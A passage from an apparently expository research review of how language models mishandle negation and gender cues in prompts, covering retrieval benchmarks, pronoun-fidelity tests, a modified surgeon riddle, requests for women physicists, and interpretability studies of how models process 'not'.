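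Among the listwise models, larger ones generally did better. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scored 11.4%, GPT-4o scored 70.1% and o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 77.3%. Some of the remaining errors may have causes other than negation. For example, GPT-4o and o3-mini both failed on a query about whether an event was officially organised, where one document mentioned formal exhibitions and the other informal ones. Answering it also requires some knowledge of how such events work.

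#### Queries that exclude something

ExcluIR tests negation in the query, as in "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Each query comes with two documents, and the system has to rank the right one first, so guessing scores 50%. A system that overlooked "besides" would tend to choose the document about tulips, which shares more words with the query.

Only cross-encoders and listwise language models scored reasonably well on both benchmarks. For most types of system, training on one benchmark didn't improve scores on the other. A system may therefore handle "unlocked" in a document but fail on "besides" in a query, or the reverse.

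Poor handling of exclusions may also do more damage in practice than the scores indicate. If a query excludes tulips but a low-compute first stage fills its short list with pages about them, a better model can only reorder those pages, not recover the ones the first stage left out.

### Are the questions too strange?

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is open to two objections as a test of negation. A model may take the "not" for a mistake, or it may spread its probability over so many right answers that "Madrid" remains the most probable single answer.

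Multiple-choice questions largely deal with the second part. In Kim and colleagues' version, three of the four options are right under negation, so random guessing would be right 75% of the time. Their four models were right between 31% and 65% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model they tested, also did worse than guessing, giving the excluded answer to about 31% of the questions rather than 25%. Even if a model divides its probability among the three right options, the wrong one needs more than a quarter of the total to come first.

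Some of these questions are also natural. In one, a passage describes how the Green Bay Packers beat the Kansas City Chiefs in the first Super Bowl, and the question is which team did not win. People do ask who lost a game, and only one of the options is a sensible answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral both chose the Packers.

The search benchmarks avoid both parts of the objection in a different way. Crowd workers wrote each NevIR query to fit a particular document, and only one of two documents is correct for each query. Search systems don't write answers, so their failures are only indirect evidence about chat models.

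The unfinished sentences from RippleEdits in Yoon and colleagues' data partly test whether strange wording caused most of the repetition. If it did, the models should have done better on them, because a sentence like "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not" is more ordinary English than the question about Madrid and harder to mistake for a typing error. Instead, three of the eight models had their lowest answer change rate on these sentences, and none had its highest. But these sentences also have many possible endings, so they don't address the second part of the objection.

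The reasoning models give some evidence that models don't generally take the "not" in the odd questions for a mistake. When Kim and colleagues asked what isn't the capital of Connecticut, o1 replied that Des Moines is not, while GPT-3.5 Turbo said "Hartford", which is. In the published examples of its reasoning, the Qwen model also treated the "not" as intended. If models generally thought it was a mistake, we would expect more reasoning to lead them to say so, or to answer the plain question anyway, but reasoning made repetition less common.

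The objection still applies to the exact percentages. Most of the natural or multiple-choice evidence comes from older models, while the figures for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 come from questions that nobody had screened for naturalness. A better test would give the newer models the same facts in ordinary settings, such as a quiz question about which of four cities is not a capital, and give the odd versions to people as well. Until then, the repetition rates of 52% and 40% are poor estimates of how often these two models would ignore a "not" that a user had a reason to write.

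## Tests of gender cues: pronouns, a riddle and requests for women scientists

A prompt can state someone's gender with a pronoun, a noun such as "father" or an adjective such as "female". Models make mistakes with all three, but few of the mistakes look as if the word were simply missing from the prompt. When models get a pronoun wrong, they have mostly copied another one from a nearby sentence. Some models give the usual answer to a well-known riddle even when the text rules it out. When asked for women physicists, recent models do seem to list women, but fewer of the names belong to physicists whom researchers can verify.

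### Pronouns in a text about two people

Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, tested whether models keep using the pronoun that a text has given for a person. Each test item is a very short story with two or three parts:

1. An introduction mentions someone by occupation and gives a pronoun. In one story, an accountant has eaten a big meal, "so her stomach was full".
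2. Up to five distractors may follow. A distractor is a true but irrelevant sentence that can pull the model towards a wrong answer. Here, the distractors are about a second person with a different pronoun, such as a taxpayer who needed coffee because "their day had started very early".
3. The last sentence returns to the first person and has a gap for the pronoun: "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns."

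The right answer is "her", no matter how many sentences about the taxpayer come in between. The group used 60 occupations and four sets of pronouns: "he", "she", singular "they" and "xe", a recently coined gender-neutral pronoun. These combine into more than five million stories, from which the group drew three samples of 2,160 for each number of distractor sentences. Two people filled the gaps in 600 of the stories, and each was right 99.8% of the time.

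The 37 models ranged from 11 million to 70 billion parameters. For most of them, the group filled the gap with each of the four pronouns in turn and took the most probable version as the model's answer, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With only the last sentence as input, the models tended to answer "he", "him" or "his".

With an introduction and no distractors, every model did better than guessing, and the best reached 95%. Accuracy was highest for "he", lower for "she" and lower still for "they" and "xe". Accuracy may have been highest for "he" partly because a model that ignored the introduction would often default to "he" and be right whenever the introduction used that pronoun.

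Most of the BERT-type models handled "xe" better than "they", even though "xe" must be far rarer in any training corpus. BERT-large, for example, was right 78% of the time for "xe" and 60% for "they". Llama-13B reached 96% on "xe", although many small models did worse than guessing. Rarity alone therefore can't explain the errors in the larger models. Competing uses of a word might explain them, because "they" usually refers to several people, while "xe" has no other use.

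#### The effect of a distractor

A single distractor sentence lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. The effect of adding more depended on the type of model. Decoder-only models, which include most current chat models, read from left to right and predict the next token. They got worse with each added distractor, and with five, Llama-2-70B was right only 37% of the time. Encoder-only models such as BERT, which can use the text on both sides of a gap, did worst with one distractor and then partly recovered. MosaicBERT, with only 137 million parameters, was still right 87% of the time with five.

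Simple copying could produce much of this pattern. The right pronoun is always the first one in the story, so a model that always copied the first pronoun would score 100%. A model that always copied the latest pronoun would score 100% without distractors and 0% with any. Gautam and colleagues warn about the first shortcut, and they suspect that learning to predict the next token makes decoder-only models favour recent words. High accuracy without distractors is therefore weak evidence that a model has connected the pronoun with the accountant, as is MosaicBERT's 87%. Each distractor also repeats the wrong pronoun, so a prompt with five distractors contains the wrong pronoun five times and the right one once, an imbalance that doesn't depend on the training data.

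The group also sorted the errors by where the wrong pronoun came from. In the accountant's story, "their" would be a distraction error, because it is the taxpayer's pronoun. If the model prefers "his" when it sees only the last sentence, "his" would be a bias error. "Xyr", the possessive of "xe", would be neither. The group left out cases where the distractor's pronoun was also the model's usual choice, since these could be either kind of error.

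Distraction and bias together accounted for 74% to 93% of the remaining errors, but a model that picked one of the three wrong pronouns at random would reach up to 67%. The figure for distraction alone is more informative, because in decoder-only models it grew with the number of distractors and levelled off just below 85%, compared with 33% for random picking.

Bias errors resemble overshadowing more closely than distraction errors do, since the model answers as it would without the introduction. In a distraction error, the model has used the context but given one person's pronoun to another. Researchers could test whether the introduction still influenced those answers by deleting it, keeping the distractors and checking whether the answers stay the same. Gautam and colleagues compared the full story only with its last sentence.

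Larger models generally made more distraction errors and fewer bias errors. BERT-large was an exception, as its errors were more often due to bias when there was more than one distractor. If the general trend continued beyond 70 billion parameters, we would expect current models to confuse two people more often than they assume a default gender. But none of the 37 models is newer than 2023, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest.

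The group also tested two chat models, Flan-T5 and Llama-2-Chat, with ten differently worded prompts and with instructions to reason step by step. Accuracy again fell as the number of distractors grew.

### The same test in German

German allows a stricter version of the test because most nouns for people mark gender. A male vet is "der Tierarzt" and a female vet is "die Tierärztin". The noun appears again in the last sentence, right before the gap, so a reader can choose between "er" (he) and "sie" (she) without the introduction. For *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) translated or rewrote the English stories for the same 60 occupations. They also included two gender-neutral forms of each noun, with the newly coined pronouns "en" and "xier".

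The tests covered seven models, including Llama-3.3-70B and two German models built on Llama. Given only the last sentence, the models chose the right pronoun for masculine and feminine nouns almost every time. They almost never produced "en" or "xier" unless an introduction had used that pronoun.

Distractors still caused a large drop in accuracy, which was close to 100% without them. Averaged over all six settings, from zero to five distractors, accuracy was 66.5% for "er" and 63.2% for "sie". The group plotted the accuracy for each setting but did not list the values. Since each setting had the same number of stories, the five settings with distractors must average about 60% for "er" and 56% for "sie".

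These results are better evidence than the English ones that a model can disregard a gender stated in the prompt. The models applied the rule when the last sentence stood alone but broke it when irrelevant sentences about someone else were added, so neither missing knowledge nor an unclear question can explain the errors. Here, too, the models mostly erred by repeating the other person's pronoun. This accounted for 57% to 95% of errors, depending on the model and the number of distractors. For Llama, the share rose from 72% with one distractor to 84% with five.

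German grammar did help in another way. The difference between "er" and "sie" was not statistically significant, whereas English models did clearly better with "he" than with "she". Mewes and colleagues attribute this to the German noun, which repeats the person's gender each time it appears. Among the neutral pronouns, average accuracy was 66.7% for "xier", with very large differences between models, but only 23.5% for "en".

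None of the seven models in the German test was a reasoning model. According to Mewes and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gautam found that reasoning models still scored barely above chance on the English test with distractors. Gautam's title reports that training in step-by-step formal reasoning improves how models handle pronouns. Together, the two findings suggest an improvement from a very low level. It would be useful to test the newest commercial models, which do far better than those of 2024 on most reasoning tests.

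### A riddle with the answer written into it

In a famous puzzle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car accident. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is the boy's mother, but many people don't think of this because they picture a surgeon as a man.

In 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, and Rabin Medical Center in Israel changed the puzzle to state outright that the boy's father is the surgeon. Some of the commercial models they tested still answered that the surgeon must be the mother. Mount Sinai's press release contains no model names or error rates, so it is evidence that the mistake happens but not of how common it is.

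The prompt contained the necessary fact, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the mistake. The stereotype that surgeons are men doesn't explain it either, because the wrong answer makes the surgeon a woman. A model that followed the stereotype would say "father", which is the right answer to the changed puzzle.

The error fits the structure of overshadowing. The dominant condition is the familiar story, with the accident, the hospital and the surgeon who can't operate. In nearly all the text that tells this story, the answer is "mother". The changed version adds a rare condition, the statement that the surgeon is the father, but the model answers as if that statement were absent. Few other gender errors let us separate frequency from stereotype in this way. When OLMo named men as female AI scientists, for example, frequency and stereotype both favored men.

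Stereotypes may still contribute indirectly, since the puzzle is famous only because people assume the surgeon is a man. Chat training could also contribute, if it rewarded models for not making that assumption. Either would make "mother" more likely, even if the model doesn't associate surgeons with women in general.

The team found the same kind of error in a case unrelated to gender. In a standard medical ethics dilemma, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. The researchers changed the text so that the parents had already agreed, but many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

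#### Familiar wording

If models rely on having seen a riddle before, they should do worse when its wording changes, even if the answer stays the same. Goldstein, Havin and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Stumpers*, gave four OpenAI models 76 published riddles of a similar kind. They then had GPT-3.5 write two versions of each riddle with different names and wording, which they corrected by hand. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solved an average of 57.8% of the published riddles but 43.4% of the enlarged set. If that set includes the originals, as its description suggests, the two models solved only about 36% of the new versions.

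Memory of the published riddles probably explains some of the difference. But Goldstein and colleagues did not test the new versions on people, so the rewording may also have made some riddles harder or less clear. The models are also more than three years old. The study is useful here mainly because it shows that familiarity with a text, which can mislead a model when someone changes a decisive detail, helps the model when the answer stays the same.

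People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out that early or smaller language models often gave the same answer. They argue that such mistakes don't prove that a person or a model lacks the relevant ability, since both may handle the same detail correctly in a less familiar setting.

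The Moses question is not an exact parallel to the changed surgeon puzzle. The name "Moses" is an error in the question, and "two" is a helpful reply to what the speaker probably meant, whereas the text of the surgeon puzzle gives the correct answer. Even so, a model might treat "father" as a mistake, because people don't normally state who the surgeon is and then ask. It might likewise treat "not" as a mistake in "What is not the capital of Spain?"

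Researchers could test this by telling the changed story in entirely new words, with another profession and no accident. A model that still answered "mother" would be relying on something other than the famous text. They could also reverse the genders, putting the mother in the car and stating that the surgeon is the mother. A model that always associates the puzzle with "mother" would then be right, while one that has learned to give a twist answer would say "father".

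### Lists of women physicists

The pronoun tests and the riddle give the gender of one person. A request for women scientists is harder in one respect, because the model has to find the people itself. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, tested such requests with LLMScholarBench, a benchmark in which 22 models recommend physicists. The models range from Llama-3.3-8B to DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models and include two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5.

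In the basic prompt, the researchers asked for leading physicists who have published in the journals of the American Physical Society (APS). They told the model to check each person against the criteria and to give full names without repeats. For the tests of gender, they asked for lists of 100 people and added one of four conditions: only female names, only male names, only neutral names, or equal representation. They sent each prompt twice a day for 31 days, from December 2025 to January 2026, except to the Gemini models, which they queried over ten days in October 2025.

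Their main measure of accuracy, which they call factuality, is the share of different names on a list that match an author in the APS records. Without any condition on gender, the average for lists of 100 was 86%. The researchers plotted the effects of the gender conditions instead of giving exact values, but the directions are clear:

| Request | Accuracy of the names | Gender make-up of the list |
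|---|---|---|
| Only female names | Fell, to the lowest level of the four | Moved furthest from that of APS authors |
| Equal representation | Fell | Became more evenly mixed |
| Only male names | Stayed high | Changed little |
| Only neutral names | Changed little | Changed little |

The request for men is a useful control. It adds the same kind of instruction as the request for women, so the drop in accuracy can't come merely from making the prompt longer or mentioning gender. It is also easy to satisfy, because most physicists are men and a model that ignored the word "male" would still list mostly men.

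### Men, invented women or real women?

A lower share of matching names has several possible explanations. The model may have ignored "female" and returned men, as OLMo did in two of its four answers about AI scientists. It may also have invented women or named real women who are not in the APS records.

The results are strong evidence against the first explanation as the main one. Espín-Noboa and Méndez measure how closely a list matches the make-up of the reference database with a score called parity. If there were only two groups, women and men, the formula would be

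parity = 1 − |w − q|

where w is the share of women on the list and q is their share in the database. Suppose that q is 20%. A list with 10% women would have a parity of 0.9, and a list of women only would have a parity of 0.2. A model that ignored the word "female" would keep the parity it had before. Instead, parity fell for all the models when the request was for women only, as it should if they followed the instruction. Espín-Noboa and Méndez themselves conclude that specific requests produce the requested composition.

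Some men may still have appeared on the lists of women. In the same example, a list with ten men and 90 women would also have a very low parity, 0.3. The researchers did not report how many men appeared, but others could count them in the published data. They also calculated parity only from names that matched a real author, and they used a program to infer gender from first names. The program performs well on average, with an F-score of 0.95, but it can't classify initials, many rare names or names outside its reference data. The gender a name suggests is also not always the person's own.

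The wording of the request makes that limitation more serious. The researchers required only that people perceive the names as female, so a model could meet the condition without knowing anything about the person. Complying with an invented but plausible name is therefore easier than if the request were for women who made particular discoveries.

The unmatched names probably include both invented and real physicists. Some must be invented, since models also produced unmatched names when no gender was specified. Others may belong to real physicists who published elsewhere or who started publishing after 2020, when the APS records end. A woman who has published under two surnames may also fail to match, although the researchers added known alternative names to reduce this problem. A real female physicist who never published with the APS meets the request's gender condition but not its condition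 of having published in APS journals.

The matching method may also exaggerate the difference between women and men. It accepts names that are only similar, and it counts a name as correct even when it matches several authors. An invented name can therefore match a real author by chance. Because the database contains many more men, this is more likely for invented male names than for female ones. Researchers could measure this effect by generating random male and female names and checking how often each kind matches an author.

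#### Fame and the length of the list

Other results from the benchmark suggest that the models had learned too few names to fill the lists. Accuracy was also lowest when the researchers asked only for Black physicists or only for physicists with fewer than 1,000 citations. Like the request for women, these requests exclude most of the famous names. Without a gender condition, accuracy fell from 95% for lists of five to 86% for lists of 100, which require names beyond the best-known people. A list of 100 women requires even less famous names. The researchers applied the gender conditions only to the long lists, and a test with five women would show whether the difference disappears when well-known names are enough.

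When the request was for scientists similar to a famous woman, 81% of the names returned were real, compared with 87% for a famous man. For randomly chosen scientists, the figures were 69% for a woman and 62% for a man. Each figure appears to rest on a single reference scientist, so the differences between women and men mean little. Fame made a larger difference than gender did. The share of real names was 12 points higher for the famous woman than for the randomly chosen one, and 25 points higher for the famous man.

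This evidence suggests that missing or hard-to-recall knowledge is a more likely cause of the errors than ignoring the condition, since even strong models often fail to get from a description to a name. Adding conditions also made the models refuse more often, which may be unhelpful but is not the same as ignoring the word "female". The accuracy figures cover only the lists the models did produce.

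#### A condition the models handled much worse

The models had far more trouble with requests for early-career scientists. The researchers counted a physicist as early-career if their publications spanned at most ten years, and as senior if they spanned at least 20. When the prompt asked for early-career scientists, only 15% of the recommendations qualified, compared with 80% when it asked for senior scientists.

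The two shares add up to 95%, which is compatible with models that ignored the career stage, since naming the same kind of people for both requests would give a total of no more than 100%. But the lists were clearly different. For "early-career", only 73% of the names were real, compared with 90% for "senior", and the mix of women and men was much more even. The condition changed which people the models named, but they usually failed to name people who met it, much as "not" can shift a model's preferences without changing its answer.

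Some of the 85% may be correct answers that the database can't confirm. It contains nobody who began publishing after 2020, and a young physicist who shares a name with an older one may match the wrong record. But the gap is so large that the database probably doesn't explain all of it. When the prompt asked for specialists in physics education, only 48% of the people recommended had published in that field.

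### Requests that leave gender open

Most audits of scholar recommendations don't specify a gender, so they don't test whether a model follows a request for women. If a user asks for 100 leading physicists and the model names 90 men, the list may reflect the field, the training data or a stereotype, but it doesn't violate the request. Even a list that matched the make-up of physics exactly would be mostly men. If the user had asked for women, the same list would be wrong.

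Good results on requests that specify a gender therefore don't predict good results on requests that leave it out, or vice versa. A model could match a field's gender balance perfectly by ignoring the word "female" and always naming the people who appear most often in its training data. Another could follow every stated gender and still name too few women when the user doesn't specify a gender.

LLMScholarBench allows both comparisons with the same models. Average parity was 0.69 for lists of 100 without a gender condition and 0.72 for lists of five. Taken literally, 0.69 means that 31% of the list would have to change category to match the database. But parity doesn't show which gender the models named too often, and part of the gap may come from physicists whose names the program couldn't classify. Lists of specialists in physics education, where 32% of authors are women, were somewhat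 more mixed than lists for condensed matter and materials physics.

Earlier audits also found that models favour some scholars over others without being told to. Espín-Noboa and Méndez summarise two from 2025. Barolo and colleagues reported that models listed many invented scholars and too many researchers with names perceived as White. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 about individual scientists. The models recognised highly cited scientists more often, and recognition was uneven across genders and regions. This unevenness could make a list of women less accurate even if the model never overlooks the word "female".

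## What happens inside the model

Behavioural tests can show that a model's answer stayed the same when "not" was added to a prompt, but not whether the model processed the word. To find out, researchers examine the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer and change some of them to see how the answer is affected. Two detailed studies of negation both found that models process "not" even when they give the answer it rules out. There is much less evidence about gender.

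### Layers, heads and how to test them

In most current language models, each token of the prompt starts as a vector, which passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer contains two kinds of component:

- Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head gives weights that add up to 1 to that token and the earlier ones, and copies information from each in proportion to its weight.
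- A multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the vector at each position separately, using thousands of units called neurons.

Every component adds its output to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the end of the prompt into a logit for each possible next token. Leaving out some rescaling, that vector is a sum:

final vector = starting vector + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

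One component can therefore make "Madrid" more likely while another makes it less likely, and the answer depends on the total.

Researchers test components in two main ways. In activation patching, they run the model on the plain prompt and save an internal value, then run it on the negated prompt and insert the saved value in the same place. If the answer moves back towards "Madrid", that value carried some of the effect of "not". In ablation, they switch a component off, for example by setting its output to zero. Because damage to any part of a network can change its output, they repeat both tests on randomly chosen components. They also use the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector directly into logits, to see which words score highest.

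*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) tested a small, early model by patching heads and by switching them off. Patching pointed to a few heads in layers 4 to 6, while switching off random heads had little effect. But it is hard to tell whether the heads identified by patching help with negation, because the paper's score may count successes as failures. The score is the log-probability of a target word after the plain text minus its log-probability after the negated text, and a positive score counts as a failure. If the target is "Paris" in a sentence about the capital of France, a positive score means that "not" made "Paris" less likely, as it should. With targets of that kind, the reported failure rate of 100% on capitals would mean that "not" always shifted the probability in the right direction. On an outside dataset, switching off the heads identified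 by patching barely changed the average score, from 0.762 to 0.755.

### Late layers that favour the usual answer

Zhou and colleagues tested larger models, with about 7 billion parameters each, on 648 paired prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Positive accuracy is the counterpart of negative accuracy for prompts without negation.

| Model | Positive accuracy | Sensitivity | Negative accuracy | Negative accuracy with attention sinking |
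|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 97.4% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 96.0% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 95.2% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 97.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 95.1% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 97.8% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

A model that ignored "not" would have a negative accuracy of only about 4% to 8% here, because it would keep preferring the answer to the plain prompt. The observed accuracy of around 50%, though close to chance, therefore puts these models about halfway between ignoring the word and handling it well. The choice of candidate answers explains little of the shortfall. When the group averaged the logits of several right and several wrong answers per prompt, negative accuracy was still only 53% to 64%.

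In versions of OLMo-2 saved during pretraining, accuracy on negated queries dropped sharply early on, then partly recovered and levelled off. The small models of Huang and colleagues also got worse before they got better, but they recovered more fully.

To find what keeps negative accuracy low, Zhou and colleagues developed attention sinking. It restricts an attention head to the current token and the first token of the text, a start marker with no content, so the head can't bring in information from the rest of the prompt. This changes attention less than it might seem, because 64% to 80% of the attention weight at the end of these prompts was already on those two tokens.

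Sinking all the attention heads from a chosen layer to the last one raised negative accuracy to between 64.2% and 68.7% when the best starting layer was used for each model. That layer was always in the second half of the stack. Some late attention must therefore have been promoting the associated answer, such as "frog" for an animal that is not an amphibian, strongly enough to override the negation. Random damage can't explain the gain, since it would push accuracy towards 50% rather than well above it.

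The group picked the best layer using the same prompts that it scored, so the gains are probably somewhat too high. The model still answered about a third of the negated prompts incorrectly. The late attention also favours the associated answer on plain prompts, where that answer is right, so it is not simply faulty. Removing it does little harm on plain prompts only because the right answer already leads by that point in the model.

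Zhou and colleagues call the responsible components "shortcut attention heads", but this experiment switched off attention in whole layers, not individual heads. In a narrower test on Llama-3.1, they switched off attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Negative accuracy fell sharply when these layers were around layer 14, rose when they were around layer 17, and hardly changed when they were much later.

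### Building "not Y" or suppressing Y

Zhou and colleagues compare two ways the helpful layers might handle a prompt about an X that is not Y, such as an animal that is not an amphibian. In suppression, the model promotes everything that fits X (all animals) and then lowers whatever fits Y (amphibians). In construction, it forms a single representation of "not Y", which directly promotes suitable answers such as mammals.

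Either way, information about "not" has to reach the word it modifies. The group trained a simple classifier to tell from the vector at the end of Y whether the prompt was negated. By layer 4, it was right almost every time on prompts it hadn't seen. This shows that the vector contains this information, but not that the model uses it.

Attention in the middle layers then carries information to the end of the prompt, and the logit lens gives a rough idea of what that information is. For "not gas", the attention outputs promoted "solid", and for "not located near the ocean", they promoted "inland". When Y was "Europe", they lowered words such as "Europeans". According to a language model judge, the outputs promoted words related to "not Y" in more than 80% of the examples and lowered words related to Y in more than 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both methods but rely more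 on construction.

The comparison of 80% with 30% is less convincing than it looks because an example counted if one matching word appeared in the top ten at any of nine layers, which gives up to 90 chances to match. Matches for construction are also easier to find, since many more words are compatible with "not Y" than with Y. The judge's instructions, for example, list "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". Running the same judge on unrelated concepts would show how many matches arise by chance. The location of the matches is better evidence. In Llama-3.1, they were most common at layer 14, in the region where sinking did the most damage.

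The researchers also examined the MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a vector down into a few components. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one component promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The researchers checked about 20 prompts, with about 50 components each, and found interpretable components that promoted particular outputs for eight of them. These are good examples, but they don't show how models usually work.

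### A shared direction for "not"

Yoon and colleagues looked inside chat models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, using their questions about topics such as capitals, occupations and colours. To study how negation works, they used cases where the model had successfully switched to another answer of the right kind, such as from "Madrid" to "Paris".

Each intervention was measured by how much of the effect of "not" it undid. Suppose the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "Madrid" is −6 for the plain question and 2 for the negated one. An intervention that lowers the difference from 2 to 0 undoes 2 of the 8 units, or 25%.

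Patching the attention between particular words showed how the effect travels in Gemma 3 12B:

| From | To | Layers with the largest effect | Effect undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | "the capital of" | 8 to 11 | 15.1% |
| "the capital of" | End of the prompt | 22 to 25 | 21.9% |
| "Spain" | End of the prompt | 28 to 31 | 15.6% |

The direct route from "not" to the end of the prompt accounted for only 1.3%. The figures come from separate interventions, so they don't add up to a total. As in Zhou and colleagues' models, "not" first affects the representation of nearby words, and attention in later layers passes the result on.

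The word "not" changed the model's vector at the end of the prompt in much the same direction whatever the question. The changes for individual questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with the mean change, where 1 means the same direction. A change this uniform can hardly specify a different replacement for each question.

To test whether the direction matters, the group subtracted the mean change from the vector. At layer 24 of Gemma 3 12B, this raised the share of questions that got the original answer from 4.6% to 41.8%. The same intervention had no clear effect in Llama 3.1 8B (19.6% before, 19.7% after) and a modest one in Qwen3.5 9B (1.1% to 11.6%). The results differ partly because the most effective layer varies between models. A follow-up on factual questions intervened at earlier layers, where removing the direction undid 21% of the effect of "not" in Llama but only 5%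 in Qwen. The evidence for a single negation signal is therefore good for Gemma and weaker for the other families.

#### From "Madrid" to "Paris"

According to Yoon and colleagues, the signal causes three changes. Some attention heads take less information from "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Others attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Certain MLP neurons then promote a particular city, such as "Paris".

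One head in layer 31 illustrates the weaker retrieval. When the model changed its answer, the share of the head's attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. This head has little influence alone, but resetting five selected heads to their values on the plain prompt undid 21.4% of the effect of "not", compared with 2.1% for random heads. Resetting 256 selected neurons undid 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons, and resetting both sets undid 35.2%. Most of the effect must therefore depend on other components, or on these heads and neurons working together with others.

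The three roles also overlap. A head in layer 25 serves as an example of a head that supports the whole answer category, but it is also among the five heads tested for suppressing the original answer. Switching it off made the original answer more likely and the alternative less likely. If it only supported the category, both should have become less likely.

These neurons both promote the alternative answer and suppress the original one. Resetting them to their plain values lowered the alternative's log-probability by 2.5 nats, so they normally raise it. But doubling their response to "not" lowered the original answer's log-probability by 8.3 nats and the alternative's by 1.1, so the extra response worked mainly by suppressing the original answer.

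Within one category, such as cities, "not" pushed the model towards much the same favourite answer even when the original answers differed. This push can favour the answer that the question excludes, which helps explain the preference negation bias in the behavioural tests.

#### When suppression is too weak

The same changes occur, in weaker form, when the model repeats its original answer. In those cases, the attention of the layer 31 head on words like "Spain" fell from 38.1% to only 17.2%. The group then took 606 repeated answers and tried to strengthen the response to "not":

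| Intervention in Gemma 3 12B | Answers still repeated |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Remove what five heads take from words like "Spain" | 94.9% |
| Double the response of 256 neurons | 58.6% |
| Both | 57.6% |

In the other three models, both interventions together left 54% to 67% of the answers unchanged. Intervening on random components had far less effect, so the selected components influence whether a model repeats itself. But more than half of the errors remained even with a doubled response, and the changed answers were not necessarily correct.

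Yoon and colleagues argue that the response fails when it is too weak to overcome the support for the original answer. This would explain why models repeat confident answers more often. But they also measured how much the selected heads supported the original answer on the plain prompt. In Gemma 3 4B, this support was clearly weaker for questions that later failed, and in the other three models there was no reliable difference. If stronger support for "Madrid" causes the errors, that support must come largely from outside these heads.

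### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies find that models process "not" even when they answer wrongly, and that they do so through both promotion and suppression. The studies disagree about which matters more and why the errors occur. Zhou and colleagues emphasise the construction of "not Y" and attribute the errors to separate late attention that overrides it. Yoon and colleagues find strong suppression, but also that the model favours one answer regardless of which answer the question excludes. They attribute the errors to weakness in the model's response to "not" itself.

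Different prompts probably explain much of the disagreement over construction. Zhou and colleagues' prompts name the class to exclude, and a familiar idea often covers what remains, such as "solid" for "not gas" or "inland" for "not located near the ocean". A model can learn a representation for ideas like these. No familiar idea covers every city except Madrid, and the question doesn't mention Madrid, so the model has to recall the answer before it can exclude it. Making "Madrid" less likely and choosing another city is a sensible method here.

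The groups may also be describing some of the same behaviour in different terms. When Y was "in Asia", Zhou and colleagues found that the attention outputs promoted "America", which they counted as construction. But "America" might be the model's default place under negation. Replacing "in Asia" with "in America" would distinguish these explanations, because a constructed representation should promote somewhere else, while a default would still be "America".

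The two studies differ in their models as well as their prompts. Zhou and colleagues studied pretrained models, while Yoon and colleagues studied chat models. Both used Llama 3.1 8B, but in different versions.

The explanations of failure are easier to reconcile because the final vector is a sum. The model answers "Madrid" whenever the components that promote it outweigh those that suppress it, which we can describe as too much promotion or too little suppression. Changing either side can reduce these errors. Sinking late attention removed a net 18% to 38% of the errors on negated prompts, and doubling the neurons' response stopped 41% of the repeated answers in Gemma 3 12B. These figures come from different prompts and count success differently, so they don't show which intervention works better. To compare them, researchers would have to try both on the same questions in one model.

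### How circuits change during training

Zhou and Yoon's groups mostly examined finished models that already respond to "not". Huang and colleagues instead followed the rise and fall of overshadowing during training, using knowledge circuits. A circuit is the small part of a network that matters most for a particular task. To find it, they paired a rare prompt with a frequent one that differed only in the distinguishing token, and estimated the importance of each connection between components:

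importance ≈ (difference in activation between the two prompts) × (effect of that activation on the preference for the right answer)

They then deleted the connections with low scores and examined the attention heads that remained.

Their prompts had five tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each token a weight of 0.2. Heads that gave the distinguishing token more than 0.2 tended to disappear from the circuit as the relative hallucination rate rose towards 100%, and such heads emerged again as it fell towards 0%. This fits the idea that the model first relies on the shared tokens and later learns to use the distinguishing one. But the researchers only observed the two changes together and did not force the heads to attend to the token, so the attention may be a result of learning the exceptions rather than what makes it possible.

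These errors may also differ from those on negated questions. In the small models, attention to the distinguishing token was low while the errors were common. In Zhou and colleagues' models, information about "not" was present from the early layers, but other components overrode it later. Both can produce the same wrong answer, and deleting the condition from the prompt may not distinguish them if the deletion hardly changes the model's answers in either case.

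#### A repair for single prompts

Huang and colleagues also tried to correct errors by running only the circuit. For each prompt, an automatic method estimates which words the model has ignored, which answer is right and which answer is displacing it. A search then finds the number of connections in the circuit that most favours the supposed right answer.

The test used invented facts and a fine-tuned Pythia model with 410 million parameters. In one example, the full model gave the wrong first token a probability of 92%, while the circuit ranked the right one first, at 51%. Another example probably has its "before" and "after" columns swapped by mistake. As printed, it seems to show the repair turning a right answer into a wrong one, but its logits match the reported scores only if the columns are switched.

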